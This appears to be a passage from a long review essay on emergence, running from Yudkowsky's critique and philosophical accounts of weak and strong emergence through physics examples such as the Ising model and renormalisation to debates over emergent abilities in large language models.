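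A bigger problem is the claim to *know* that the phenomenon follows from its parts. Physicists can solve the Schrödinger equation exactly for a hydrogen atom and get the right answer, so they have good reason to trust it for larger molecules. Somebody who says that intelligence emerges from neurons in this sense should be able to point to a simpler case they have worked out the same way.

A few commenters had seen "emergence" used mainly in research, as a label for questions that deserved more work, which is the opposite of a stopsign. They may well be right about the researchers they had read. By Yudkowsky's own account, a word is a stopsign only for particular people, so he should have said who used "emergence" that way.

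### Did anyone make this mistake?

Yudkowsky's essay quotes nobody who explains intelligence as emergence. He says only that he has lost track of how often he has heard people do so, and at least one commenter complained about the missing references. In 2025, a post on LessWrong accused him of attacking a straw man by comparing emergence to magic. It proposed a narrower meaning, in which a stable system meets persistent friction, settles into a new balance and then supports something new. Once a road network has become efficient, for example, it can support large-scale food transport. By this definition, the noise and heat of traffic aren't emergent, although they come from many cars.

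A commenter searched the web for "the power of emergence" and quickly found an interview in which Steven Johnson, who wrote a popular book on the subject, called emergence "something magical that happens in certain systems". The commenter later replied that redefining the word does not answer a complaint about how people use it.

The interview is weak evidence. Johnson went on to describe ants that follow simple rules without knowing what the colony needs, so he probably meant that the result is wonderful. As another participant pointed out, anyone can search the internet and find careless remarks about almost any subject.

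Better evidence comes from two decades before Yudkowsky's essay. Hillis (1988), a computer designer, wrote that the idea of intelligence as an emergent behaviour owed much of its popularity to its "apparent inscrutability". People could believe that thought has physical causes and still deny that anyone could use those causes to explain it. For those who feared a mechanistic account of the mind, he wrote, ignorance of the details provided "a reassuring fog in which to hide the soul".

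In 2009 Yudkowsky complained that everyone who defends the word "emergence" gives it a different meaning. He was answering the programmer Eric Raymond, who thought "emergent" meant that neurons, or groups of neurons, could not alone explain intelligence. The 2017 post insisted on exactly this meaning too, but its own definition required only that the parts lack the property. Almost everyone agrees that a single neuron isn't intelligent. The claim that nobody could ever explain intelligence in terms of neurons is far bolder, and philosophers use a different name for it.

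### Weak emergence

Philosophers generally call something emergent if it depends on smaller parts but is in some way independent of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*. They disagree about how much independence this requires. Mark Bedau, in *Weak Emergence* (1997), requires very little independence. He calls a large-scale state of a system *weakly emergent* if we can derive it from the rules the parts follow, the system's starting state and anything that affects the system from outside, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules one step at a time.

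Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead, and each with eight neighbours. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours and otherwise dies. The *R-pentomino* is a pattern of five living cells, and its first step looks like this:

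```
Start        After 1 step
. X X        X X X
X X .        X . .
. X .        X X .
```

The middle cell of the R-pentomino has four living neighbours, so it dies. Two dead cells on the left have three each, so they come alive, and the pattern now has six cells. Some patterns in the Game of Life grow for ever because they never stop producing *gliders*, groups of five cells that travel diagonally across the grid. Nobody knows how to find out whether this one does except by running the game. It spreads irregularly, produces some gliders, and settles down after 1,103 steps. Apart from the gliders, the remaining cells just fit into an area of 51 by 109 cells.

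We can sometimes predict what a pattern will do without running the game. A square of four living cells never changes, because each has three living neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two. A glider repeats its shape every four steps, so we can calculate where it will be after a million. But no method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. Conway proved that patterns in the game can act as a general-purpose computer, and no method can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop.

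Weak emergence in Bedau's sense does not depend on human ignorance, because even a being that could calculate far faster than we can would have to go through the steps. A claim of weak emergence can also be wrong. If someone found a formula giving the R-pentomino's fate directly, that fate would no longer count as weakly emergent. Bedau knows of no proof that such a formula is impossible, and relies on nobody having found one.

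Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, uses "weak emergence" more loosely, for anything unexpected given the principles that govern the parts. Emergence in this sense depends on the observer, so a glider in the Game of Life might stop being emergent for someone who has played the game for years. In an older note attached to the paper, Chalmers rejects the definition of an emergent property as one that the whole has and none of its parts has, because it would make filing cabinets and decks of cards emergent. He prefers to define emergence as simple parts, combined in simple ways, producing complex and interesting behaviour.

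Bedau's definition is very broad too. He accepts that a knife's ability to slice bread might be weakly emergent from the behaviour of its molecules, and says that weak emergence is "the rule rather than the exception". This is close to Yudkowsky's complaint about quarks. Bedau answers that scientists have to pick out the interesting cases. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* narrows the definition to exclude large-scale randomness.

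One of Bedau's cases is a computer model of evolution in which simulated creatures look for food and their genes determine how they react to their surroundings. Bedau and his colleagues added a gene for each creature's own mutation rate. They suspected that a population does best when it mutates enough to discover new behaviour but not so much that it loses what already works. As this idea predicts, mutation rates evolved towards a middle range, between about one in a thousand and one in a hundred. When the researchers scrambled all the behavioural genes at step 333,333, the creatures had no useful behaviour left to preserve, and the mutation rate rose sharply before falling again.

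Bedau calls these patterns weakly emergent, but he predicted them from the idea of a balance between keeping old behaviour and trying new behaviour, not from that label. Other researchers can learn from the label that they will need a simulation to see what happens.

### Strong emergence

Chalmers calls a phenomenon *strongly emergent* if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He later developed the distinction in *Strong and weak emergence* (2006). Patterns in the Game of Life don't qualify, because they all follow from the rules and the starting pattern. Chalmers thinks consciousness, the fact that it feels like something to be a person, is the only clear case.

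He gives two reasons. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still couldn't deduce what it is like to see red. A world physically identical to ours but without consciousness also seems logically possible. Chalmers thinks that in our world the same brain state always comes with the same experience, but that this connection is a basic law of nature that we would have to add to the laws of physics. By contrast, he expects that a being with unlimited calculating power could deduce the facts of chemistry, biology and economics from physical facts and facts about consciousness.

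Both arguments are controversial. Many philosophers doubt that our failure to imagine a deduction shows that none exists, and vitalists made much the same inference about life.

Bedau called strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" ten years before Yudkowsky made the same comparison. Bedau was criticizing a version defended by the philosopher Timothy O'Connor, in which the whole affects its own parts through new powers that don't come from those parts. Philosophers call this *downward causation*. Bedau also complained that its defenders kept citing the same scientific papers, most of them then about 25 years old, which suggests that few scientists had found the idea useful.

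The philosopher Jaegwon Kim partly agrees with Chalmers about consciousness. In *Making Sense of Emergence*, Kim (1999) says that to explain a property in terms of lower-level ones, we define it by what it does, find what does this, and explain how. For a kettle's automatic shut-off, we would define it as whatever turns the kettle off after boiling, find the metal strip that does this, and explain how it bends. Kim thinks early supporters of emergence were wrong about chemistry and biology but probably right that nobody could predict what experiences feel like from a complete knowledge of the brain. He writes that engineers can design a new kind of machine that processes information but wouldn't know how to start designing one that feels pain, unless they copied something already known to be conscious.

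Kim's best-known objection is that a strongly emergent cause would contribute nothing to its supposed effect. It relies on the principle that there is "no more than one complete, independent cause of a given effect" (*Kim on Causal Exclusion*).

1. Suppose that a woman touches a hot stove and feels pain, and that her pain is strongly emergent from the state of her brain.
2. She pulls her hand away. The movement is a physical event, and physical events in her nerves and muscles are a complete cause of it.
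3. If the pain were a further, independent cause, the movement would have two complete causes, which the principle rules out.
4. So the pain did not make her move her hand.

A believer in strong emergence can accept this conclusion, but it is hard to believe that pain never makes anyone do anything. The alternative is to deny step 2 and say that the laws of physics don't fully determine what happens in a brain. Some particles in brains should then behave in ways that can't be predicted from those laws, and physicists could in principle look for this. Chalmers leaves both options open. He knows of no clear case of downward causation, and thinks if there is one, it is most likely to involve measurement in quantum mechanics.

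Kim's argument may prove too much. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, asks whether it would make all causation above the level of fundamental physics an illusion, so that a brick could never break a window. This conclusion can be avoided because the principle applies only to independent causes. A brick is made of its particles and breaks the window by means of them, so it doesn't compete with them as a second cause. The same is true of weak emergence. A traffic jam makes a driver slow down, but only because the cars in front of her do. Bedau accepts this harmless kind of downward causation and discusses it further in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*.

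### Which kind of emergence Yudkowsky refuted

Yudkowsky's criticism works well against strong emergence as an explanation. To call consciousness strongly emergent is to say that we can't deduce it from physics, which doesn't tell us which systems are conscious or why. Kim (2006) makes a similar point in *Emergence*, which lists the lack of a "positive" account of emergence as an unsolved problem. Chalmers is less vulnerable to this criticism than most, since he uses the term to argue that new laws are needed and doesn't claim that it supplies them. A law that matched particular brain states with particular experiences would be a real theory that could turn out to be wrong.

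The criticism does not apply to weak emergence as Bedau defines it. To show that a state is weakly emergent, one must first specify the rules for the parts, and those rules are the kind of model Yudkowsky wants to see after the words "emerges from". The sequence of 1,103 steps explains the R-pentomino's fate, though it may be too long and detailed for anyone to find enlightening.

Most people who say that intelligence is emergent don't mean that it is impossible to explain in principle. They also don't claim to have rules for neurons that would produce intelligence in a simulation. Yudkowsky is right that they haven't explained intelligence, even if what they say is true. Bedau is similarly cautious about consciousness. He writes that if we had good evidence that consciousness was weakly emergent, we would know that its emergence was not mysterious, but we would still have to solve the other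 puzzles about it.

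## How physics and complexity science use emergence

Many physicists trace their idea of emergence to "More is different", a four-page article by the American physicist Philip Anderson. Mainwood (2006), in *Is more different*, calls it the source of a movement of "New Emergentists", and *Fifty years of 'More is different'* (2022) credits Anderson with crystallising the idea. The physicist Ross McKenzie noted in a blog post, *Polanyi and Emergence before "More is Different"* (2016), that the article does not seem to contain the word "emergence", and that the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had expressed similar ideas earlier.

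Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, accepts that all ordinary matter obeys the known laws of electricity and quantum mechanics, but denies that anyone can therefore work out from those laws what the world is like. He was answering colleagues who thought that only particle physicists still did fundamental research. A leader in materials science had told a meeting on the field's fundamental problems that few or none were left.

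Superconductivity is Anderson's best evidence. Physicists had all the laws they needed to explain it for about 30 years before anyone succeeded. They lacked the idea of *broken symmetry*, which Anderson introduces using molecules as examples.

An ammonia molecule is a pyramid, with one nitrogen atom above a triangle of three hydrogen atoms. The laws of physics don't favour this shape over the same pyramid turned inside out, and the nitrogen passes through the triangle and back about 30 billion times a second. Over any longer period, the molecule is as symmetrical as the laws. Phosphorus trifluoride has the same shape but heavier atoms, and nobody had seen it turn inside out, although in theory it eventually should. A sugar molecule with about 40 atoms never does, and stays in one form even though the laws allow both equally.

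Anderson challenges his readers to predict the behaviour of ammonia from quantum mechanics without first picturing the molecule as a pyramid. This tests human ingenuity, so it supports weak emergence at most, and he doesn't argue for strong emergence. But he shows that a concept for describing large systems can lead to discoveries. He thinks that if nobody had understood broken symmetry in superconductors, Brian Josephson would probably not have found the effect named after him, in which a current crosses a thin barrier between two superconductors without any voltage.

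### A magnet

An iron magnet loses its magnetism when heated above about 770°C and can regain it on cooling. Physicists study this kind of change with the Ising model, a grid of atoms, each a tiny magnet that points up or down. Two neighbours have less energy when they point the same way, so they tend to line up, while heat tends to randomise their directions. The magnetisation, *m*, is the average direction. It is 1 if every atom points up, −1 if every atom points down, and 0 if they are evenly split.

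The simplest way to calculate *m* is *mean-field theory*, which treats every atom as if its neighbours were exactly average.

1. Suppose that the average direction is *m*. The neighbours then pull each atom towards that direction with a strength proportional to *m*.
2. Heat works against the pull. By a standard rule of statistical physics, the atom's own average direction is tanh(*m* Tc/T). Here T is the temperature, measured from absolute zero, and Tc is a constant that is larger if the atoms have more neighbours or interact more strongly. The function tanh is almost equal to its input when the input is small, and levels off at 1 when it is large.
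3. This atom is no different from the others, so its average direction must also be *m*.

The magnetisation therefore has to satisfy

m = tanh(m Tc/T).

Suppose T is 1.25 times Tc and all the atoms start by pointing up, so *m* is 1. Putting 1 into the right-hand side gives 0.66. Putting 0.66 in gives 0.49, then 0.37, and the values shrink toward zero. At 0.8 times Tc, the same procedure gives 0.85, 0.79 and 0.75, and settles at 0.71. Tc is the *critical temperature*, above which the interactions between the atoms are too weak to keep them aligned.

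| Temperature | Magnetisation |
|---|---|
| Above Tc | 0 |
| 0.99 Tc | 0.17 |
| 0.8 Tc | 0.71 |
| 0.5 Tc | 0.96 |

Below Tc, 0.71 and −0.71 both solve the equation. Nothing in the model favours up over down, but a large magnet ends up pointing one way or the other, like the sugar molecule. Only an infinite magnet would keep its direction for ever, but Anderson answers that in a large enough body a reversal would take far longer than the age of the universe.

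The equation also predicts what happens if we change the parts. Weaker interactions between the atoms, for example, mean a lower critical temperature.

Mean-field theory is least accurate near Tc. There, real atoms form patches that point up and patches that point down, so an atom in the middle of a patch has neighbours far from average. For a flat square grid, we can compare the theory with an exact solution that grew out of Lars Onsager's 1944 work. Mean-field theory puts the critical temperature about 76% too high. At 1% below the true critical temperature, the exact magnetisation is 0.69, whereas mean-field theory gives 0.17 at 1% below its own critical temperature.

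McKenzie (2026), in *Emergence: from physics to biology, sociology, and computer science*, explains that the number of dimensions also matters. A single line of atoms won't become a magnet at any temperature above absolute zero, although mean-field theory predicts that it will if it is cold enough. Reversing every atom beyond some point in the line leaves only one pair of neighbours mismatched, and in a long line heat will always cause some of these mismatches. In two and three dimensions, the theory correctly predicts that there is a critical temperature but gets wrong how the magnetisation vanishes at that temperature.

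Physicists use a *critical exponent* to describe how the magnetisation vanishes. Just below Tc, the magnetisation is proportional to (1 − T/Tc) raised to this exponent, which is 1/2 in mean-field theory, 1/8 for the flat grid and about 0.33 in three dimensions. Halving the distance to the critical temperature reduces the magnetisation to 71% of its previous value in mean-field theory, 92% on the flat grid and about 80% in three dimensions. Mean-field theory gives the right exponents only in four or more dimensions, so its exponents are wrong for real, three-dimensional magnets.

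### Why different materials share an exponent

Water and steam become more alike as we heat them under pressure, until their densities are equal at a critical point. The difference in density vanishes with the same exponent as the magnetisation of the three-dimensional Ising model, which is a grid of tiny magnets. Certain liquid mixtures and alloys also share this exponent. Physicists call such agreement *universality*. According to McKenzie, physicists regarded the Ising model as irrelevant even to magnetism between about 1920 and 1950 because it left out the quantum mechanics of real magnetic atoms.

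The explanation comes from the *renormalisation group*, a method for finding out which details still matter when we look at a system from further and further away. It grew out of a suggestion by the physicist Leo Kadanoff in the 1960s. For a magnet, it works roughly like this:

1. Divide the grid into blocks, say three atoms wide, and replace each block with one large "atom" that has the block's average direction.
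2. Work out how the blocks would have to interact to produce the same large-scale patterns as before.
3. Shrink the picture until the blocks are as close together as the atoms were, and start again.

Above the critical temperature, the patches of matching atoms have a typical width, called the *correlation length*. Each round makes them narrower compared with the grid, so the magnet looks hotter. Below the critical temperature, the patches that point the wrong way shrink, so the magnet looks colder. Exactly at the critical temperature, there are patches of every size, and the picture looks the same after every round.

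Two materials may start with quite different interactions. In one, for instance, atoms may also weakly affect others two places away. But the rules for the blocks change with each round, and near the critical temperature most of these differences fade until both materials follow practically the same rules.

The exponents depend on how fast the remaining differences grow. On the flat grid, a magnet that is 0.1% away from its critical temperature looks about 0.3% away after one round, while its patches become a third as wide. The width of the patches is therefore inversely proportional to the distance from the critical temperature, and this power of −1 is one of the exponents. Two materials that end up following the same rules have the same growth rates, so they have the same exponents.

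Some differences between materials still matter. The exponents depend on the number of dimensions and on whether a magnet's atoms can point in any direction or only up or down. The arrangement of neighbours can matter even more. McKenzie gives the example of atoms that tend to point the opposite way from their neighbours. They settle into a chequerboard on a square grid, but on a triangular grid three neighbours can't all be opposite to one another, and the atoms don't settle into a regular pattern at any temperature above absolute zero. So we can also use the theory of universality to predict when two materials will behave differently.

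### Descriptions that leave things out

Replacing a block of atoms with its average is an example of *coarse-graining*, which means replacing many small-scale details with a few summary variables. Laws that use only these variables and still make good predictions form an *effective theory*. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) mentions fluid dynamics, which predicts how water flows from quantities such as pressure without following each molecule.

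People can discover an effective theory before they know anything about the details it leaves out. McKenzie points out that physicists completed the theory of elasticity, which describes how solids bend and stretch, before they knew how atoms are arranged in crystals. The theory even gave them a clue about the forces between atoms. If the atoms of a cubic crystal only pushed and pulled in pairs along the lines between them, two of the three numbers that describe its stiffness would be equal, but in many elements one is up to three times the other. In 1914, Max Born explained the discrepancy with forces that also depend on the angles between atoms.

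Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, define emergence using coarse-graining, which replaces a system's exact state with a summary. Suppose we know the exact state of a system and want a summary of its state one minute from now. We could summarise the state first and then apply the large-scale laws for a minute, or apply the small-scale laws for a minute and then summarise the result. If both routes give at least approximately the same answer, the large-scale theory emerges from the small-scale one.

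Most summaries fail this test. A ball two metres up, for example, may be rising or falling, so we can't predict where it will go next from its height alone. If we include its velocity, we can predict its flight and ignore its atoms. Yudkowsky asked his readers what isn't emergent, and on this definition a theory of height alone is an example.

Carroll and Parola then sort the cases by how the summary relates to the parts.

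| Type | How the large-scale description relates to the parts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | The small-scale theory need not have separate parts | Ordinary mechanics from quantum mechanics |
| 1a, direct | Each large thing consists of a local group of parts, and a short formula summarises them | The Earth's orbit, from its centre of mass |
| 1b, incompressible | As in 1a, but there is no short formula | Gliders in the Game of Life |
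| 2, nonlocal | Some large-scale things depend on parts scattered widely | A treaty between countries |
| 3, augmented | Some large-scale variables don't depend on the parts at all | Consciousness, according to some philosophers |

The first four are kinds of weak emergence, and the last, Type 3, is close to strong emergence. In Type 3, the extra variables make no difference when only a few particles are present, so particle physicists could have missed them in their experiments. Carroll and Parola work out what such a theory would look like but see many reasons to doubt that one exists for fundamental particles.

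They don't require emergent behaviour to be new or surprising, because people are surprised by different things. Instead, they separate 1a from 1b by the length of the shortest formula. We can calculate the Earth's centre of mass with a short formula, but to define a glider we more or less have to list the cells. The length of the shortest formula doesn't depend on who is looking, although in general nobody can calculate it exactly.

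Their test still allows some trivial theories. If we summarise every possible state of the world as "something exists", both routes lead to the same answer and we learn nothing. A brain's weight passes almost as easily, because it hardly changes from minute to minute. Carroll and Parola say they don't address when useful patterns exist or how to measure them.

### Causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has proposed such a measure. He and his colleagues introduced the theory of *causal emergence* in 2013, and *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) argues that a summary can be more informative about causes and effects than a complete description of the parts.

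One of his examples is a system with four states. From states 1, 2 and 3, it moves at random to one of those three, each with a probability of one third. From state 4, it always stays in state 4. Hoel measures how well the present state determines the next one with a quantity called *effective information*:

1. Start the system in each of the four states equally often. The next state is then equally likely to be any of the four, which is an uncertainty of log2(4), or 2 bits.
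2. Now suppose that we know the starting state. If it was state 4, no uncertainty is left. If it was one of the others, three outcomes are equally likely, which leaves log2(3), or about 1.58 bits. The average is three quarters of 1.58, or about 1.19 bits.
3. Knowing the starting state therefore removes 2 − 1.19, or about 0.81 bits of uncertainty. This is the effective information.

Next, we can treat states 1, 2 and 3 as a single state, A, and call the other one B. Each state is always followed by itself. If we start in A and B equally often, the next state has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and knowing the starting state removes all of it. So the effective information is 1 bit, which is 0.19 bits more than before.

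Unlike A and B, a grouping of state 1 with state 2 and state 3 with state 4 would fail Carroll and Parola's test, because what happened next from the second group would depend on which of its two states the system was in.

It seems odd that we can gain information by throwing details away, but the two calculations also used different starting frequencies. The system started in state 4 a quarter of the time in the first calculation and half the time in the second, because B is one of only two states. We can repeat both calculations with the same starting frequencies, dividing the remaining starts evenly among states 1, 2 and 3.

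| Share of starts in state 4 | Four-state description | Two-state summary |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The summary's advantage disappears when both descriptions use the same starting frequencies. Under that condition, no summary can contain more information than the full description, so the objection applies beyond this example. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has raised a version of it.

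Hoel acknowledges that his effect comes from changing these frequencies. He compares a summary to a code for sending messages over a noisy line. The engineer Claude Shannon showed that a line has a maximum capacity, and that a sender may have to use some signals more often than others to reach it. Here the capacity is 1 bit, and the two-state summary reaches it. Hoel also suggests that starting states may sometimes occur in nature in the proportions that suit a summary. But a scientist who knew those proportions could use them with the four-state description too.

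Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, defend the equal frequencies by arguing that they make the measure depend only on the system's own rules, not on the data collected. Yet the measure also depends on how finely we divide the states. If seven states shuffle among themselves and an eighth stays put, the effective information of the full description is about 0.54 bits. With 999 shuffling states, it is about 0.01 bits. The summary scores 1 bit in both cases. The full description scores lower because it includes more random detail, even though it contains all the information in the summary.

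Another objection comes from classical mechanics, where every exact state leads to exactly one later state and comes from exactly one earlier state. Such a system already has the highest possible effective information, so no summary of it can have more. Hoel replies that nobody knows whether the most basic level of nature is like this, and that scientists could still use the measure when they can't observe or control that level.

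Hoel's theory has some support from other measures of causation. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, found that more than a dozen measures could give a higher value for a summary than for the full description when the small-scale behaviour was noisy or many states led to the same result. Causal emergence therefore doesn't depend on one formula, but this doesn't show that the summary contains anything missing from the full description. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, lists two faults in the original theory: it relies on effective information, and it picks out a single best level and leaves out the rest.

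A more modest reading of emergence is easier to defend. According to *Causal Geometry* (2020), the best causal model of a system is the one that best matches the changes an experimenter can make. Someone who can turn a heater up or down but can't move single molecules will do better with a theory about temperature. That is a good reason to use the theory, but it depends partly on the experimenter's equipment.

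### What the word adds

Anderson apparently didn't use the word "emergent", and we can delete it from everything above about magnets without losing any numerical results. The equation, the blocks and the exponents explain the magnet, and a physicist who had never heard the word could use all of them.

"Emergence" is a little more informative in Carroll and Parola's sense. "Fluid dynamics emerges from the motion of molecules" means that we can predict the flow from a few averages and ignore the other details of the molecules' motion. But we can't check this claim until someone finds the averages and the laws that connect them, and it is these averages and laws that explain the flow.

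Physicists also disagree about what "emergence" means. Unlike Carroll and Parola, McKenzie keeps the common definition, that an emergent property is one the whole has and its parts lack. He calls this novelty. He lists many other features people associate with emergence, such as universality, unpredictability and sudden change, and says nobody has established whether any of them is necessary or sufficient for novelty. A reader told that superconductivity is emergent may not know which of these the writer means. She learns more from "broken symmetry", because she then knows what kind of theory to look up.

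*What is emergence, after all?* (2025) calls it "a great disservice" to sell the science of complex systems by making emergence mystical. It recommends making claims about emergence testable by using measurable quantities, including information flow and symmetry breaking. Hoel's measure is an attempt at this. Its critics could show exactly where the extra 0.19 bits came from, which they couldn't have done if he had said only that the whole is more than the sum of its parts.

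Scientists also use the word "emergence" when they argue about which research deserves money and prestige. McKenzie thinks that scientists' views on emergence affect which questions they ask and how they divide their resources. Anderson made this kind of argument when he insisted that research on large systems is as fundamental as research on particles. He may well be right, but his argument doesn't explain how a superconductor works.

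Calling something emergent can also suggest where to look. McKenzie advises scientists to search for a scale between the parts and the whole where new units form and interact only weakly. In a magnet, these units are the patches of matching atoms, and physicists found the exponents by studying them. Someone who follows the same advice for a brain or an economy still has to find out what the units are.

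## Emergent abilities in language models

Wei, Tay and colleagues gave "emergent" a narrower meaning for language models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They say nobody can therefore predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. They trace the idea to Anderson's article and compare the ability's appearance to a phase transition, like the one a magnet undergoes at its critical temperature.

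The best-known example is three-digit addition. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives figures credited to Ganguli and colleagues. A model with 6 billion parameters gets 1% of the sums right and one with 13 billion gets 8%, but one with 175 billion gets 80%, which few people would have predicted from the two smaller models' scores.

But the last model is about 13 times as large as the second, which is only about twice as large as the first. These figures include no models between the last two, so we can't tell how steep the rise was. We also can't tell at what size the ability appeared. Wei and colleagues say that GPT-3, a family of models from OpenAI, could add and subtract three-digit numbers from 13 billion parameters, but the model of that size scored only 8%, which would be a failing mark on a school test.

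The two parts of the definition don't have to go together, because an ability can be missing from small models and still be predictable. Water at 90°C isn't boiling, but anyone who knows its boiling point can predict that it will boil with a little more heat. Similarly, a small model that can't add might have some other measurable property that we can use to predict how large a model must be to add. Much of the later research has been a search for such a property.

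### How steady progress can look like a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a five-token answer earns a point only if all five tokens are right. A model that gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵.

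| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 4 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

A large improvement in per-token accuracy, from 20% to 50%, hardly changes a model's score for whole answers. A further improvement to 90% raises that score by 56 points. The number of wrong tokens falls much more evenly over the same range.

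The argument begins with the model's *loss*, its error at predicting text. The loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, which is the logarithmic score from the toy-dog example with its sign reversed. Average loss usually falls smoothly as models grow. With natural logarithms, the accuracy per token is about e^(−loss), and the chance of getting all *L* tokens of an answer right is about e^(−*L* × loss). So a small fall in loss can greatly increase the chance of getting a long answer right.

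We can also run the formula backwards. If the answer to a three-digit sum were three tokens, one for each digit, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would mean that the models got 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. Each doubling in size would then add about 19 percentage points between the first two models and about 13 between the last two, so there is no jump on this measure. The calculation is only an illustration, because errors in carrying affect several digits at once and models don't always split numbers into single digits.

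Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they scored the same answers by the number of tokens that needed correcting, the sudden improvement became gradual. They also wrote more test questions, because a model that gets one answer in 3,000 right will probably score zero on a 100-question test and appear to have no ability. With enough questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. Accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

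Multiple-choice tests can also produce a jump, because a model that gives the correct one of two options a probability of 49% gets no marks, while at 51% it gets full marks. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests for language models, and found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That figure would mean less if most of the tests used those rules anyway. Their experiments on image-processing networks are more direct evidence. By choosing a strict enough score, they made an "emergent ability" appear where nobody had reported one.

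Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the models' loss improved even while their scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that strict marking of the final answer doesn't explain why the steps leading to it become better than chance. The formula has the same gap, since it starts from the accuracy per token and doesn't explain why that accuracy rises.

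### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. If a model adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 instead of 9,724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. The objection is good for judging whether a model is useful, because a shopkeeper needs the whole total to be right. It is weaker for forecasting what larger models will do, since getting more digits right may be an early sign of getting whole sums right.

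Berti and colleagues also object that Schaeffer and colleagues set too high a threshold for calling a result on BIG-Bench emergent. The test divides the difference between the best and worst scores by the typical change from one model to the next, and requires a result above 100. Berti and colleagues suggest that anything above 20 might count. But their own example, four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, gives 8.5, which is below both thresholds.

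Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve benchmarks, the models improved from the start. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems, they did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Before then, they scored about 25% on MMLU, an exam with four options per question.

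Du and colleagues also found the threshold when they measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which varies continuously. The result was less clear with the *Brier score*, the smooth measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, and it began to improve before the threshold.

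A model can improve its Brier score, where lower is better, without assigning more probability to the right answer. Suppose it gives 25% to the correct option and 75% to one of the three wrong ones. Its score is 0.75² + 0.75², or about 1.13. If it instead gives all four options 25%, its score improves to 0.75, even though the correct option's probability hasn't changed. Some of the smooth progress that Schaeffer and colleagues found may therefore come from models becoming less overconfident.

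Du and colleagues have shown that some abilities appear once a model's loss falls below a threshold, then improve gradually. Models of different sizes performed equally well when they had the same loss, so performance depended on how well a model had learned to predict text, whether it did so by being larger or by training for longer. They propose to define emergent abilities by loss instead of size. The threshold loss of 2.2 applies only to their own text and way of dividing it into tokens, and they don't know why the threshold is there.

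Berti and colleagues summarise two later studies that looked at many more models. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed public test results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. But if each family of models improves abruptly at a different size, combining the results of thousands of models will produce a gradual curve.

Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained between 200 and 250 small models of each size on tasks such as counting, changing only the random numbers used in training. Near the critical size, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not. If 40% of models succeed at one size and 60% at the next, the most common outcome switches from failure to success, although the chance of success has risen by only 20 percentage points. Developers usually train only one large model of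 each size, so the results suggest that luck may determine whether they see a jump or a smooth rise. The researchers still found two groups when they used a smooth measure, so the scoring rule can't be the whole explanation.

### Attempts to explain the jumps

One possible cause is *in-context learning*, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Berti and colleagues describe how Lu and colleagues tested four families of models on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models showed no emergent abilities on 20 of them. The two exceptions tested knowledge of Hinduism, which relies on memory, and the grammar of nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that the other abilities depended on in-context learning. They thought that *instruction tuning*, extra training in following instructions, improved performance without producing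 real reasoning.

Berti and colleagues doubt that this conclusion holds for newer models, which do far better on mathematics and science questions. High scores don't show how a model gets its answers, but Lu and colleagues ran their tests before these models existed. Their explanation also leaves open why larger models are better at learning from examples.

An experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025) supports a link between in-context learning and sudden improvement. They took a model trained mainly on English and continued training one version on Basque alone and another on Basque mixed with 20% English. Both became equally good at predicting Basque text, but only the version with English suddenly improved on multiple-choice questions, gaining eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000. The Basque-only version had lost nearly all its ability to learn in context within the first 2,000 steps.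 Including English in only the first tenth of training was enough to restore the improvement.

Elhady and colleagues therefore identified something they could change to bring the ability back, so their explanation passes the kind of test that "energy makes it move" fails. Their result also counts against the idea that a model's loss determines what it can do, since these two models had almost the same loss on Basque but different abilities. Du and colleagues had compared only models trained on the same mixture of text.

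Gu and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation based on models' limited capacity. They mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large amount of web text. Until the biographies' share of the mix passed a threshold, a model learned almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold. Both thresholds appeared in the model's loss, so they did not depend on a strict scoring rule.

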